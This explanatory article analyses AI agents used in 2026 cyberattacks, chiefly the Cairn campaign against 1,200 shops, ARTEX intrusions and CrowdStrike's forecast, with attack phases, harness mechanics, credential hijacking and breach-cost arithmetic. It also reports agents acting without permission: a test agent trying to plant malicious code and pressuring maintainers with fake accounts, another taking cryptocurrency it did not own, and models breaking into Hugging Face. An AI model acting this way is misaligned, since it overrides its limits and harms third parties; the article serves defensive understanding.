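# AI agents in the cyberattacks of October 2026

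## What the October 2026 reports said, and the terms they use

In the second half of 2026, security researchers described a series of cyberattacks in which AI agents did much or nearly all of the work. An AI agent is a language model that receives a goal and tools, then chooses and carries out its own steps. Attackers of every kind had already used AI throughout 2025 to speed up and refine their existing techniques, according to the annual threat report from CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security company. Two news reports, published a day apart in October 2026, brought the attacks involving agents to a wider readership.

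*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), published in the business magazine Fortune on 21 October, reported that autonomous attacks were becoming more common because AI models had improved. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that models had become much better at analysing large amounts of code and could now operate other software, where they once only produced text. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that agents run day and night for a fraction of what human attackers cost. Forlini's leading example, one hacker's campaign against more than 1,200 websites, came from a Reuters investigation, *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), published on 19 October. Reuters worked from the observations of Snorre Fagerland,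 a researcher at the security company NorForge, and independently examined the hacker's activity to identify the victims.

The second report, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026), appeared in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive on 22 October. It covered research that CrowdStrike had released the day before on four groups that used AI agents, a narrower base than the first report's. CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next 12 months.

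Forlini's claim is about how many attacks there are and Geller's is about how much skill an attack takes, so evidence for one does little to support the other. If a handful of expert hackers ran more campaigns than before, the number of attacks would rise even if no novice had gained anything. The support for the claims also differs. The academics are well placed to explain why better models help attackers, but explaining a rise doesn't show how many attacks there were. CrowdStrike has first-hand knowledge of intrusions, but it also sells protection against them, and its warning about the next 12 months is a forecast.

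### How a break-in proceeds

The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024), an early policy study, breaks down how much AI helps hackers by attack phase and type of attacker, because the help varies with both.

A typical intrusion starts with a search for targets. The attacker works out which of an organisation's computers can be reached from the internet. These might include its websites, its login pages or a forgotten control panel. The attacker then looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that offers a way in. Using that flaw requires a working method, called an exploit. If the exploit succeeds, there is a breach, even if no data is taken. The first computer rarely holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker collects passwords, gains higher privileges and moves on to other machines, a stage called lateral movement. Finally, the attacker copies out the data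 or does whatever else the break-in was for.

Parts of this took little skill long before language models. Anyone can run a free scanning program that finds exposed computers and checks them for known flaws. The middle steps were harder. Finding an uncatalogued flaw in one company's set-up, turning it into a working exploit and moving through an unfamiliar network all require a person to read an unexpected result, guess what it means and try something else, and few people do this well. Hackers who could only run other people's tools tended to get stuck when a tool failed.

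That is also where agents make the most difference. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), published by the news site Axios, describes two free programs, ARTEX and Cairn. The hacker supplies a target and an objective. The agents draw up a plan, look for vulnerabilities and try possible entry points with hacking tools. When an attempt fails, they share what they found and change tactics, so the hacker no longer has to understand each failure. Google's threat analysts drew the same conclusion about resources that CrowdStrike drew about skill. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026), published by the trade site SecurityWeek, reports their warning that AI lets attackers with modest means operate on a scale once typical of states.

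Dekel and Fakterman (2026) studied several agent-run campaigns in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a report for Unit 42, the threat-research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found that the agents still used standard tools but left distinctive traces.

Speed is the other difference that researchers stress, but the published figures are easy to misread because they measure different things. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the gap between an attacker's first access and the first move to another computer. For criminal groups in 2025 it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In a warning that Sabin reported, the FBI said some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours. The FBI measured from the choice of target, well before first access, until the attacker had privileged access, so its figure doesn't show that agents are slower than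 people. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE in September 2026 that an agent working for a group the company calls VAULT PANDA ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about 19 a minute. No human types at that rate for an hour, but an agent can run many commands that lead nowhere, so the count doesn't measure its progress.

### Models, harnesses and agents

A model here is a trained language model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It takes in text and produces text, but it cannot scan a network or open a file on its own.

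The harness gives it those abilities. Geller defines a harness as the software that connects a language model to external resources. In outline, the harness sends the model the goal and a list of available tools, the model replies with a command, and the harness runs the command and sends back the output. This loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or someone stops it. The agent is the model and harness working together. The Norwegian Computing Center's *AI agents* describes an agent as software that can plan and carry out tasks for a user, with tools and access to other systems that a traditional chatbot lacks.

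Each pass through the loop uses tokens, the small units of text, often shorter than a word, in which AI companies measure and bill model use. A long attack takes many passes, so token spending is the usual measure of the cost of an agent's attack. Someone other than the hacker may pay that cost. According to Sabin, Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal the credentials for other people's AI accounts and then using those accounts to run further attacks.

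Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses made mainly for programmers. ARTEX is a harness for penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Hackers use it without authorisation, and CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes one such campaign, which took data from South Korean financial institutions. Cairn is a general problem-solving harness that runs several agents together. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, quotes a post on X in which the developer of Cairn wrote that it "was not designed for hacking attacks". Journalists call these programs frameworks, platforms or tools.

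A harness can often run another company's model, and press accounts regularly fail to make this clear. Reuters wrote that the 1,200-site campaign appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Forlini restated this as DeepSeek and "Claude Code models", but Claude Code is a harness. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose models share its name. The hacker may have used Anthropic's harness to run DeepSeek's model, or may have used Anthropic's Claude models as well, and Reuters' wording fits either. The difference affects whose safeguards failed, because Anthropic can train Claude to refuse a request but has no such control over a DeepSeek model running inside Claude Code. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that an espionage group ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model, so the phrase "an ARTEX attack" identifies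 the harness but not the model.

Models also differ in who controls them. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, and the developer can refuse requests or ban an account. Refusals come from guardrails, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Ji told Forlini that attackers can choose open models of similar ability, which may be harder to set up but cost less. Open-source harnesses such as Cairn and ARTEX are also free to download, but they do nothing until someone connects them to a model, which can be open or closed.

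In its October report, CrowdStrike distinguished AI-assisted attacks from agentic ones. An AI-assisted attack is any attack in which AI helped, even if it only wrote some code or translated a message. Agentic attacks are a narrower category in which, in CrowdStrike's words, "AI agents make decisions and execute commands". Surveys that count all AI-assisted attacks will therefore produce much larger numbers than surveys that count only agentic ones.

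### Three things that the coverage mixed

By the end of October, some security experts were calling the month "Black October". Lake (2026) reviewed its incidents for Fortune in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. From her account, readers can distinguish three developments that headline writers treated as one.

In some incidents, a human hacker chose the goal and used agents to carry out the attack. These incidents include the website campaign and the ARTEX intrusions in South Korea.

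In other cases, an AI company's agent did something nobody had authorised, and no outside attacker was involved. Lake's examples vary considerably in seriousness. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge. The agent could not solve it within the rules, so it tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainers into accepting it, which they refused to do. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own to pay the fees for a coding task, though the coins were on a test network and had little real value. Another example is barely a security incident: a Claude model at Anthropic fetched aggregate vote counts from a public data site in Georgia without being asked.

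The third development is the use of AI to find flaws in software. One example is PHP2Shell, the name for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites use. The flaws were roughly ten years old when researchers found them with the help of AI models. Finding a flaw is not an attack, and it allows developers to issue a patch, a software update that removes the flaw, but attackers can also learn from the discovery where to look.

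The best-known case of the summer shows how easily incidents involving companies' own agents can be confused with attacks by criminals. Forlini described an agent's attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, then presented a hacker's attack in October on the coding platform OpenCode as more of the same. But the agents at Hugging Face were OpenAI's own models, as Alspach (2026) wrote in *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, a report from a security conference. The intrusion was real, but it isn't evidence that criminals are attacking more often. The two kinds of incident also need different remedies. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant, told Lake that companies should test AI only on machines with no connection to the internet. That would have prevented several of the incidents with companies' own agents, but it would not stop a criminal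 who has downloaded Cairn.

Many security incidents that autumn had no known link to AI. For example, Sabin reports that an unknown group infected about 178 major websites with malware in less than a day through a service the sites shared, with no sign so far that AI was involved.

### Events from July to November 2026

Many dates in the table are disclosure dates. Researchers often publish weeks or months after an attack, and one November entry concerns break-ins from August and September. The cluster of entries in October and November is therefore a poor guide to when the attacks took place.

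| Date (2026) | Event | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Agents acting without permission | Alspach; Forlini |
| July | A Claude Mythos 5 agent in a UK government test tries to plant malicious code in a software project | Agent acting without permission | Lake |
| August | The Israeli firm Gambit Security finds that Russian-speaking extortionists used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations | People attacking with AI | Claims Journal |
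| September | Gambit describes a campaign in which a hacker's agents broke into 25 companies and took 600,000 or more credit card records | People attacking with agents | Claims Journal |
| 25 September | A Chinese-speaking hacker begins the campaign against more than 1,200 websites | People attacking with agents | Claims Journal |
| 7 October | CrowdStrike reports the ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions | People attacking with agents | CrowdStrike |
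| 18 October | OpenCode's founder reports 48 hours of non-stop attack | People attacking with agents | Forlini |
| 21 October | CrowdStrike publishes its study of four groups that use agents | People attacking with agents | Geller |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the PHP2Shell flaws as under active attack, five days after saying it had seen no exploitation | AI finding flaws | Lake |
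| 29 October | CrowdStrike reports VAPOR PANDA's use of ARTEX, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days | People attacking with agents | CrowdStrike; Sabin |
| 12 November | Unit 42 reports 25 operations with Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September | People attacking with agents | Sabin |
| 13 November | The FBI warns of ARTEX attacks worldwide; Amazon reports thefts of AI credentials with the same tool | People attacking with agents | Sabin |
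| 16 November | Google reports an intrusion with Cairn in the US aerospace sector | People attacking with agents | Sabin |
| 24 November | Unit 42 publishes its study of the traces that agents leave | People attacking with agents | Dekel and Fakterman |

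## One hacker's agents against 1,200 websites

On 25 September 2026, someone who wrote in Chinese began using AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Over the next three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. They broke into the sites of more than 100 companies, including three large ones identified by Reuters, the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins.

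Reuters wrote of one hacker, and Colliander (2026), in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, went further and described a lone hacker. Snorre Fagerland's own account, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), which he signed with his first name only, is less specific. He treats 14 control panels as a single "activity cluster" because information on the panels linked them, and he calls whoever runs them an actor in one place and a group in another. He has high confidence that the cluster is malicious, but that is little indication of how many people are behind it, since a small team sharing the same scripts would leave much the same traces.

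### How the campaign came to light

Snorre Fagerland found the campaign because the attackers had left their control panels open to the internet. While investigating the card thefts that it described in September, Gambit Security had recovered the attacker's server and found several AI harnesses on it, including Cairn. Fagerland knew that users often control such tools through a web page and often forget to secure it. He looked for these pages with Shodan and Censys, two commercial search engines for internet-connected devices. Most of the pages he found required a password, but many of the Cairn panels did not.

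From about 2 October he watched new panels appear. Some were empty, and others belonged to legitimate security teams, who were publicly exposing their clients' weaknesses. After excluding these, he judged more than 20 panels likely to be malicious. The 14 in the Chinese-language cluster held over 1,100 attack projects, far more than any other group.

The open panel let Fagerland read the targets, the instructions and the agents' running notes while the attacks were still going on. Such access provided unusually good evidence, because investigators normally arrive after a break-in and have to reconstruct it from traces the intruder left on the victim's machines.

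The sample is skewed, though, because it includes only attackers careless enough to leave their panels unsecured. Every malicious panel he found seemed to be run for money, and he saw no obvious work by states. This did not reassure him, because he said state hackers presumably know how to secure a dashboard. His count of two dozen panels is therefore a minimum, and it is little help in understanding how skilled attackers use Cairn.

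A panel also records what the agents reported, and a language model's reports of success can be false. NorForge checked some of the claims. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, the researchers found a working web shell on the site of a large parts supplier. A web shell is a hidden page that lets an outsider control a server, and this one allowed file uploads. A few victims also confirmed break-ins to Reuters. But for most of the 100 or more companies, the public evidence is the agents' own record, so the total could be somewhat too high.

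The panels held hundreds of passwords, access keys and other secrets that the agents had collected. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that an automated checking tool found 11% of them valid. Many of the others may have been out of date, or the tool may have been unable to test them.

### What Cairn does

Snorre Fagerland thinks that "autonomous penetration testing engine", a common description of Cairn, is too narrow for a general problem-solving harness.

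Each task in Cairn is a project with a starting point, called the origin, and a goal that the user sets in advance. In an attack, the origin is the target website and the goal might be lasting access to its server. The agents work toward the goal by repeating a cycle. An agent writes down an "intent", meaning what it will try next, then tries it, and whatever it learns becomes a "fact". Facts go onto a blackboard that every agent on the project can read. The human operator can also add hints there.

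Cairn can draw the whole process as a graph that spreads out from the origin. Fagerland published one from an attack on a major American online retailer. Several branches failed, and one reached the goal, a web shell on the retailer's site. Cairn's agents keep proposing new things to try for as long as the operator pays for them, whereas a conventional scanner stops at the end of a fixed list of checks.

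Cairn's developer, who goes by le1xia0, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In the post on X denying that hacking was Cairn's purpose, le1xia0 added that any harmful use "is not my intention". That is believable, given that legitimate testers were using Cairn too, but it doesn't help much in practice, because a target and a goal look the same on the panel whether or not the target's owner has agreed to the test.

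*Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026), an article for an Italian security blog, lists the names the operators gave their agents. One name combines Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which suggests that the hacker ran DeepSeek's model inside Anthropic's harness. Fagerland warned that these names are only clues and that he had seen no bills to confirm them.

### What the human did and what the agents did

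The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, or roughly 60 words of English. They outlined the preferred ways of breaking in and left the rest to the agents. Reuters concluded that the hacker "did almost none of the work".

That is a fair description of the break-ins, but it understates the preparation. One typical task, which Snorre Fagerland translated from Chinese, begins by describing the targets as confirmed shopping sites in four countries, each with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, where a program that operates a web browser had already checked that a customer could place an order. So before the agents started, somebody had chosen the countries and traffic range, and had built or borrowed software to exclude sites that didn't really sell anything. Fagerland inferred that the operator had also automated the supply of tasks. Somebody also had to set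 up 14 panels and pay for the models.

The hacker may have chosen this range of traffic deliberately, because a shop of that size handles enough payments to be worth robbing and may not have a large security staff. This is a guess, and the well-known companies on the victim list don't fit it well. SharkNinja's affected site carried only product support information, and a contractor ran the one connected with Cummins. Either the filter let some unusual sites through, or the agents started at a company's shop and found a less protected site connected to it.

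Fagerland's favourite example shows how the second could happen. The agents found no weakness in a big company's public application, so they searched digital records for other machines connected with the company. They found a control panel that anyone could reach from the internet, with a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, the agents reported that they had used the flaw to make the server run their commands.

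"It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Reuters, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted. A script kiddie is a hacker who can only run tools that other people wrote. Fagerland has worked in the field for nearly three decades, so his opinion carries some weight. But he picked this case out of more than 100 because it impressed him, and the typical break-in was presumably less impressive. The example still shows that when the obvious route failed, the agents looked for another one without being told to.

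The agents' successful break-ins took a little under 23 hours on average, and Antipov reports that some jobs ran for more than five days. A hundred successes at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours of work. The campaign had been running for only about 500 hours when Reuters went to press, so the agents must have been working on at least four or five of the eventual victims at once, on average. If the failed attempts lasted as long as the successful ones, the average would be more than 50 sites at once. Nobody has published how long the failed attempts lasted, so the true average could be anywhere between those figures.

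### "AI agent babysitters"

According to the subtitle of Forlini's Fortune article, hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters". The phrase appears in quotation marks with no speaker named, so it is best credited to Forlini and Fortune.

The babysitter comparison does not suit this case very well, because a babysitter keeps watch and steps in when something goes wrong. Forlini's own opening sentence describes a hacker with no further work to do once the agents had started, and Fagerland told Reuters that agents could now complete complex intrusions "from start to finish without human intervention". The automated supply of tasks also suggests that the hacker was not closely involved. Cairn does let an operator watch the blackboard and add hints, and some operators may have used it that way. Watching leaves no trace on a panel, so one can't rule it out here either. But with dozens of projects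 probably running at once, one person could not have paid close attention to each.

The Chinese-speaking hacker looks more like a dispatcher, deciding where to send the agents and what they should bring back. A person still had to do the last step, turning access to a server into money, but the panels show little of that.

### What a breach cost

Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $4.17 for each of the 1,200 attempts and $50 for each of the 100 breaches. About 8% of the attempts succeeded. Radar Digital reports NorForge's own calculation, which uses rounder figures of about $5 per project and a success rate of about 10%, and also arrives at $50 per breach. Both calculations come from the same estimate, so their agreement doesn't make the result more certain.

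NorForge never saw how many tokens the agents had used, and it acknowledged considerable uncertainty in its estimate. The groups it studied also differed on when a job was complete, so a "success" in one may not be a success in another.

Suppose a breach is worth V dollars to the attacker, an attempt costs c dollars, and it succeeds with probability p. On average an attempt brings in p × V. It pays for itself when

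p × V > c, or equivalently V > c / p.

With c at $4.17 and p at 8.3%, the attacker profits if an average breach is worth more than $50. This threshold, c / p, equals total spending divided by total breaches, so it is the same whether the agents tried 1,100 sites or 1,300. An error in the $5,000 or in the number of real breaches changes the threshold by the same factor.

The condition also explains why an attacker who fails 92 times in 100 can still profit if each failure costs $4. A human team could not work this cheaply. If a person paid $10 an hour spent just two hours on each of the 1,200 sites, the total would be $24,000, or $240 per breach, even if the person matched the agents' success rate in less than a tenth of the time. At the agents' 23 hours per site, the total would be $276,000, or $2,760 per breach. The wage is hypothetical, and a skilled hacker would abandon hopeless targets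 early, but the gap is large enough to remain even if these assumptions changed considerably.

Chandrasekaran, the Illinois computer engineer, cited the $50 figure when he told Forlini that agents fundamentally change "the economics of exploitation". He is right about the cost of getting in if the estimate is even roughly correct.

Prices are also falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If the cost of hacking fell at the same rate, the campaign would cost about $385 in the autumn of 2027, or 32 cents per attempt and less than $4 per breach.

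The table shows how much an average breach must be worth for the attacker to break even. The top row assumes Fagerland's estimate is ten times too low, and the bottom row applies one year of price decline, using Epoch AI's figure.

| Cost per attempt | 8.3% of attempts succeed | 1% succeed | 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41.67 | $500 | $4,167 | $41,667 |
| $4.17 | $50 | $417 | $4,167 |
| $0.32 | $3.85 | $32 | $321 |

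Even in the top row, a break-in at the observed success rate costs only $500, so break-ins were cheap unless Fagerland is wildly wrong.

The price decline matters most for targets that attackers used to leave alone. At today's estimated cost, a site where a breach is worth $50 is worth attacking only if the agents succeed at least 8.3% of the time. After a 13-fold fall in price, a success rate of 0.64% is enough. Very small businesses would also become worth attacking, since at the present success rate a breach worth $5 would cover the cost of the attacks.

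The bottom row may be a poor forecast. Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests, but live websites change, and their owners can repair them. Attackers may also prefer to spend the savings on better models, which would keep the cost per attempt steady while raising the success rate. Shop owners can run the same software against their own sites at the same falling price and fix the flaws it finds.

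The sum leaves out the servers behind the 14 panels and the hacker's time choosing targets and writing the automation. It also assumes that the hacker paid for the tokens, which attackers with stolen AI accounts do not. The largest omission is probably the work of turning a breach into cash. Someone has to find the valuable data or misuse the payment system, then find a buyer, with some risk of arrest. If that takes a day of skilled work per victim, the $50 is a minor expense and cheaper models will not remove the bottleneck.

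The victims' costs are also missing, and they don't depend on the attacker's. A company that finds an intruder on its server has to investigate and clean up whether the attacker spent $5 or $5,000 to break in.

### The victims' replies and the missing data

Reuters asked the companies what had happened. Deere said that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja said that the hack had affected a standalone site that held only product support information, and that it had contained the threat. Cummins was still investigating a report of a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor ran for it. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, according to the story in Claims Journal. The other companies in the Cairn data did not reply.

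These answers make the campaign look less dramatic than the list of names does. SharkNinja described a peripheral site, and Cummins, which had not confirmed a breach, pointed to a vendor's site. No public evidence shows that the agents reached the core systems of any of the three large companies. But companies have reason to describe a breach as small, and "no indication" of access can mean that the logs were clean or that there were few logs to check.

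The evidence supports more than 100 reported break-ins, but Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. This is the biggest gap in the story, and it limits what one can say about harm.

The hacker's plan may explain why no thefts are known. Snorre Fagerland thought the cluster was trying to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems in order to make money from it later. If so, a web shell on a shop's server in mid-October was the intended result, and card theft could still follow unless the shop found it first.

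The victims therefore needed to learn of the break-ins quickly. NorForge worked with Reuters to notify them and tried to get the malicious panels taken offline. It kept the panels' addresses out of its report because anyone who opened a panel could have read the victims' passwords. Radar Digital reported that some panels stayed accessible during the investigation because it was up to the hosting companies to remove them. The panels also appeared to let an outsider interfere with the agents. NorForge's researchers did not try this, so they did not learn whether they could have stopped an attack in progress.

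### Other people using Cairn

The Chinese-language cluster was the busiest of several. In *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, Arghire (2026) counted at least three groups using Cairn to gain lasting access or steal money. According to the Reuters story, another hacker Fagerland watched stole a trove of credit card data. Yet another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, but Reuters did not report that it worked.

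A case from November has much firmer evidence of theft. The security company SOCRadar came across another open server, which held a card-theft operation's agent logs, scripts and stolen data. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises the findings. Between 17 and 25 November, the operator used Strix, an open-source harness for penetration testing, to examine 26 companies that handle payments or advertising referrals for online shops. The stolen card data came from three of them, in Spain, Britain and the Russian market. Of the 737,793 card numbers, 400,250 had not expired and 184,965 came with the security code that many online shops ask for.

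The choice of targets explains much of the haul. The operator had screened 188 online merchants to find which payment companies received their customers' full card details, then attacked those companies. A payment processor holds the cards of many shops, so breaching three processors could yield more cards than breaching a hundred individual shops. At about $3 per target, attacking the 26 companies would have cost less than $100, although the $3 may cover only the Strix stage. The operator also generated about 130 million combinations of usernames and passwords to try on payment and betting sites, but the surviving logs contain no successful login.

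Cairn's role is less certain than the theft itself. SOCRadar has medium confidence that Cairn agents copied the cards. ThreatRoundup left out that qualification and reported in its headline that agents stole them, while Paganini (2026) used the broader and safer term "AI-assisted" in *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks*. SOCRadar has notified the victims without publicly naming them and has not linked the operation to any known group. It had not seen the cards on sale, but the operator had already put them in the format that stolen-card shops use.

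## CrowdStrike's four campaigns and its warning about low-skilled hackers

The hacker behind the 1,200-site campaign used an elaborate harness that somebody else had written. CrowdStrike's report of 21 October 2026 covers four groups that used AI agents in their attacks, two with sophisticated harnesses and two with simpler ones. Geller reports that the two with simpler harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to running such campaigns on a larger scale is the token budget, meaning how much model use the attacker can pay for, and that "engineering complexity" matters less.

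CrowdStrike says it documented several incidents in 2026 in which agents made decisions and executed commands, whereas earlier attackers had mostly used AI to write tools. Geller describes the attackers as automating "aspects of" their campaigns, a more modest description than Reuters gave of the Cairn hacker, who "did almost none of the work".

### The token-budget claim

A simple harness can be little more than the basic loop between a model and its tools, while a sophisticated one, such as ARTEX, divides the work among several agents and keeps track of what each has learned. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), a commentary on CrowdStrike's separate findings about the tool, describes a hierarchy of agents.

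The groups with simple harnesses still managed "numerous" break-ins, so attackers evidently don't need that kind of engineering. This part of CrowdStrike's conclusion is convincing even with only two groups, because a couple of clear cases can show that something isn't necessary.

The other part, that the token budget is the main barrier, needs more evidence. Even if engineering is ruled out, the main barrier could be something other than money, such as the quality of the model, the supply of poorly defended targets or the time it takes to exploit a breach. Stronger evidence would be that similar attackers who spent different amounts got results in proportion to their spending.

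Engineering and money are also partly interchangeable. Suppose an attacker has a budget of B dollars, an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p. The expected number of breaches is

N = p × B / c.

N is about 100 with the estimates for the 1,200-site campaign (B = $5,000, c = $4.17 and p = 8.3%). Doubling the budget would double the number of breaches, as long as equally weak targets remained, but so would a better harness that halved the tokens used per attempt or doubled the success rate. CrowdStrike's claim therefore holds only if better engineering makes little difference to p and c. The phrase "numerous organizations" isn't enough to tell whether that is true, because it doesn't specify how many targets each group tried or how much it spent.

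The claim is most plausible for long attacks on difficult targets. In one ARTEX intrusion, according to Trent, the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. Input tokens are the text that a model reads, as opposed to the text it writes. Prices differ greatly between models, but the arithmetic is simple:

| Price per million input tokens | Cost of 1.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|
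| $0.10 | $140 |
| $1 | $1,400 |
| $5 | $7,000 |

These prices are illustrative, and the real bill may have been lower, because an agent resends much of the same text at every step and many providers charge less for repeated text. But even $140 is more than 30 times the estimated average cost of an attempt in the 1,200-site campaign. At $5 per million tokens, planning this intrusion would have cost more than that entire campaign. An attacker with a few thousand dollars can attack many weak sites or a few strong ones, but probably not both.

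Some attackers get around their own token budgets by taking over a company's access to language models, which CrowdStrike calls LLMjacking, according to SiliconANGLE. In a case from May 2026, the attacker gave a compromised account administrator privileges at a cloud provider, then submitted the form required to unlock the provider's AI models. The attacker could then use the models on the victim's token budget.

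If CrowdStrike is right about tokens, attackers with money, including states and established criminal groups, should gain the most. This is in tension with its warning about low-skilled hackers, who may not be rich. The two claims can both be true if a small budget is enough to start, which looks affordable at $50 per breach, and a large one is needed only to attack at scale.

### The 12-month forecast

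Geller reports CrowdStrike's warning that hackers with little skill will probably become "a lot more dangerous" within a year, which means by October 2027. The reasoning behind such a forecast runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents can supply the skill that these hackers lack.
2. The harnesses are free and easy to run.
3. Tokens are cheap.
4. So people without much skill will be able to do what only skilled hackers could do before.

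The argument also assumes that nothing outside the list holds these people back, and that defenders don't improve at the same pace.

CrowdStrike had made similar claims before. In August 2025, when it released its annual threat-hunting report, Adam Meyers said that AI was lowering the barrier to entry for intrusions. In February 2026, its next annual threat report concluded that AI had "elevated less sophisticated threat actors and amplified the most advanced ones", as quoted in ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*. So the company presents the October forecast as the continuation of an existing trend. If AI improves both groups, as the February report says, low-skilled hackers could become much more dangerous and still be as far behind the experts as before.

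"Dangerous" could mean that these hackers attack more organisations, that they get into better-protected ones or that they do more damage once inside. The evidence that they attack more organisations is much better than the evidence for the other two.

The clearest sign that the forecast was right would be attackers who had previously failed, or had committed only very simple crimes, breaking into organisations that used to keep such people out.

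### Do agents supply the missing skill?

Agents can do much of the technical work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models could complete about half of the cyber tasks the institute rated as apprentice level, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring a human with more than ten years' experience. Models have improved considerably since then, and the Cairn agents found another way into a large company, which took problem-solving skills that novices used to lack.

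But these results measure what a model can do, while the forecast is about how much it helps a person. A novice might give the agent a bad target or stop it just before it succeeds. Or the agent might need so little direction that a novice does as well with it as anyone else.

An older Meta study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan et al., 2024), directly measured how much an AI model helps people hack. It recruited 62 Meta employees, half of whom had experience in offensive security. Each person first tried a simulated hacking challenge using the internet, then another of similar difficulty using both the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither the novices nor the experts did significantly better with the model.

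With 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone took the unaided challenge first, so practice should have made the model look more helpful than it was. The larger problem is that the experiment is out of date, because the participants used a chatbot and had to understand its advice, type the commands and work out what had gone wrong. Novices get stuck on these steps, which an agent handles itself. The null result is therefore weak evidence against CrowdStrike's forecast.

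An up-to-date trial would test novices with agents, experts with agents, and agents given only a standard instruction. If all three did about equally well, human skill would no longer matter much for the tasks tested. If the experts did far better, agents would be helping novices without replacing what experts know. Comparing novices with and without agents would show how much more dangerous agents had made them, but not the gap between them and experts.

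CrowdStrike's earlier article, *AI vs. AI*, cannot fill this gap. It claims that with AI "even low-skilled operators can execute complex, multi-stage campaigns in minutes". Its demonstration is a simulated intrusion that CrowdStrike ran with its own attack engine, with the prevention features of its Falcon security software switched off so that the attack could run to the end. This is a reasonable way to show each stage of an attack, but it doesn't show how a low-skilled person would have done or what would have happened with the protection on.

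### Were the attackers unskilled?

The complexity of a harness is a poor guide to the skill of its user. A skilled hacker may choose a simple harness because it is quick to write and good enough for the job, while a novice can download Cairn, which is far more elaborate than anything the novice could build. The two groups with simple harnesses are therefore not necessarily low-skilled, and the finding about them supports the forecast less than it first appears to.

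Some of the attackers known to use agents are experienced. Trent says that VAPOR PANDA, the espionage group in CrowdStrike's separate ARTEX findings, has been active since 2021 and that a human operator directs its agents. The group's use of agents shows that they are useful to experts, but it is little evidence of how much they help people with no experience.

Amazon reported the clearest case of a less skilled attacker. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker got in through login pages exposed to the internet and weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls' software. Amazon judged that the attacker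 had limited technical ability. When the attacker couldn't get into better-protected systems, they moved on to easier ones.

This is good evidence for part of CrowdStrike's forecast. AI let somebody of limited skill attack on a scale that would once have needed a larger or more capable team, but it didn't get that person past competent defences. Amazon saw this limit with the models of early 2026. The models available in October were stronger, so they may help unskilled attackers get further. On this evidence, the forecast is most likely to come true for organisations with weak passwords, exposed login pages and old software. Many of these had escaped attack only because unskilled hackers didn't have time to try them all.

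The forecast's second premise, that harnesses are free and easy to run, is mostly true. Setting up Cairn or ARTEX requires renting a server, connecting a model and writing a sensible instruction, but these are ordinary computing tasks that a chatbot can mostly explain. The unsecured Cairn panels suggest that even people who skip basic precautions can get the software working.

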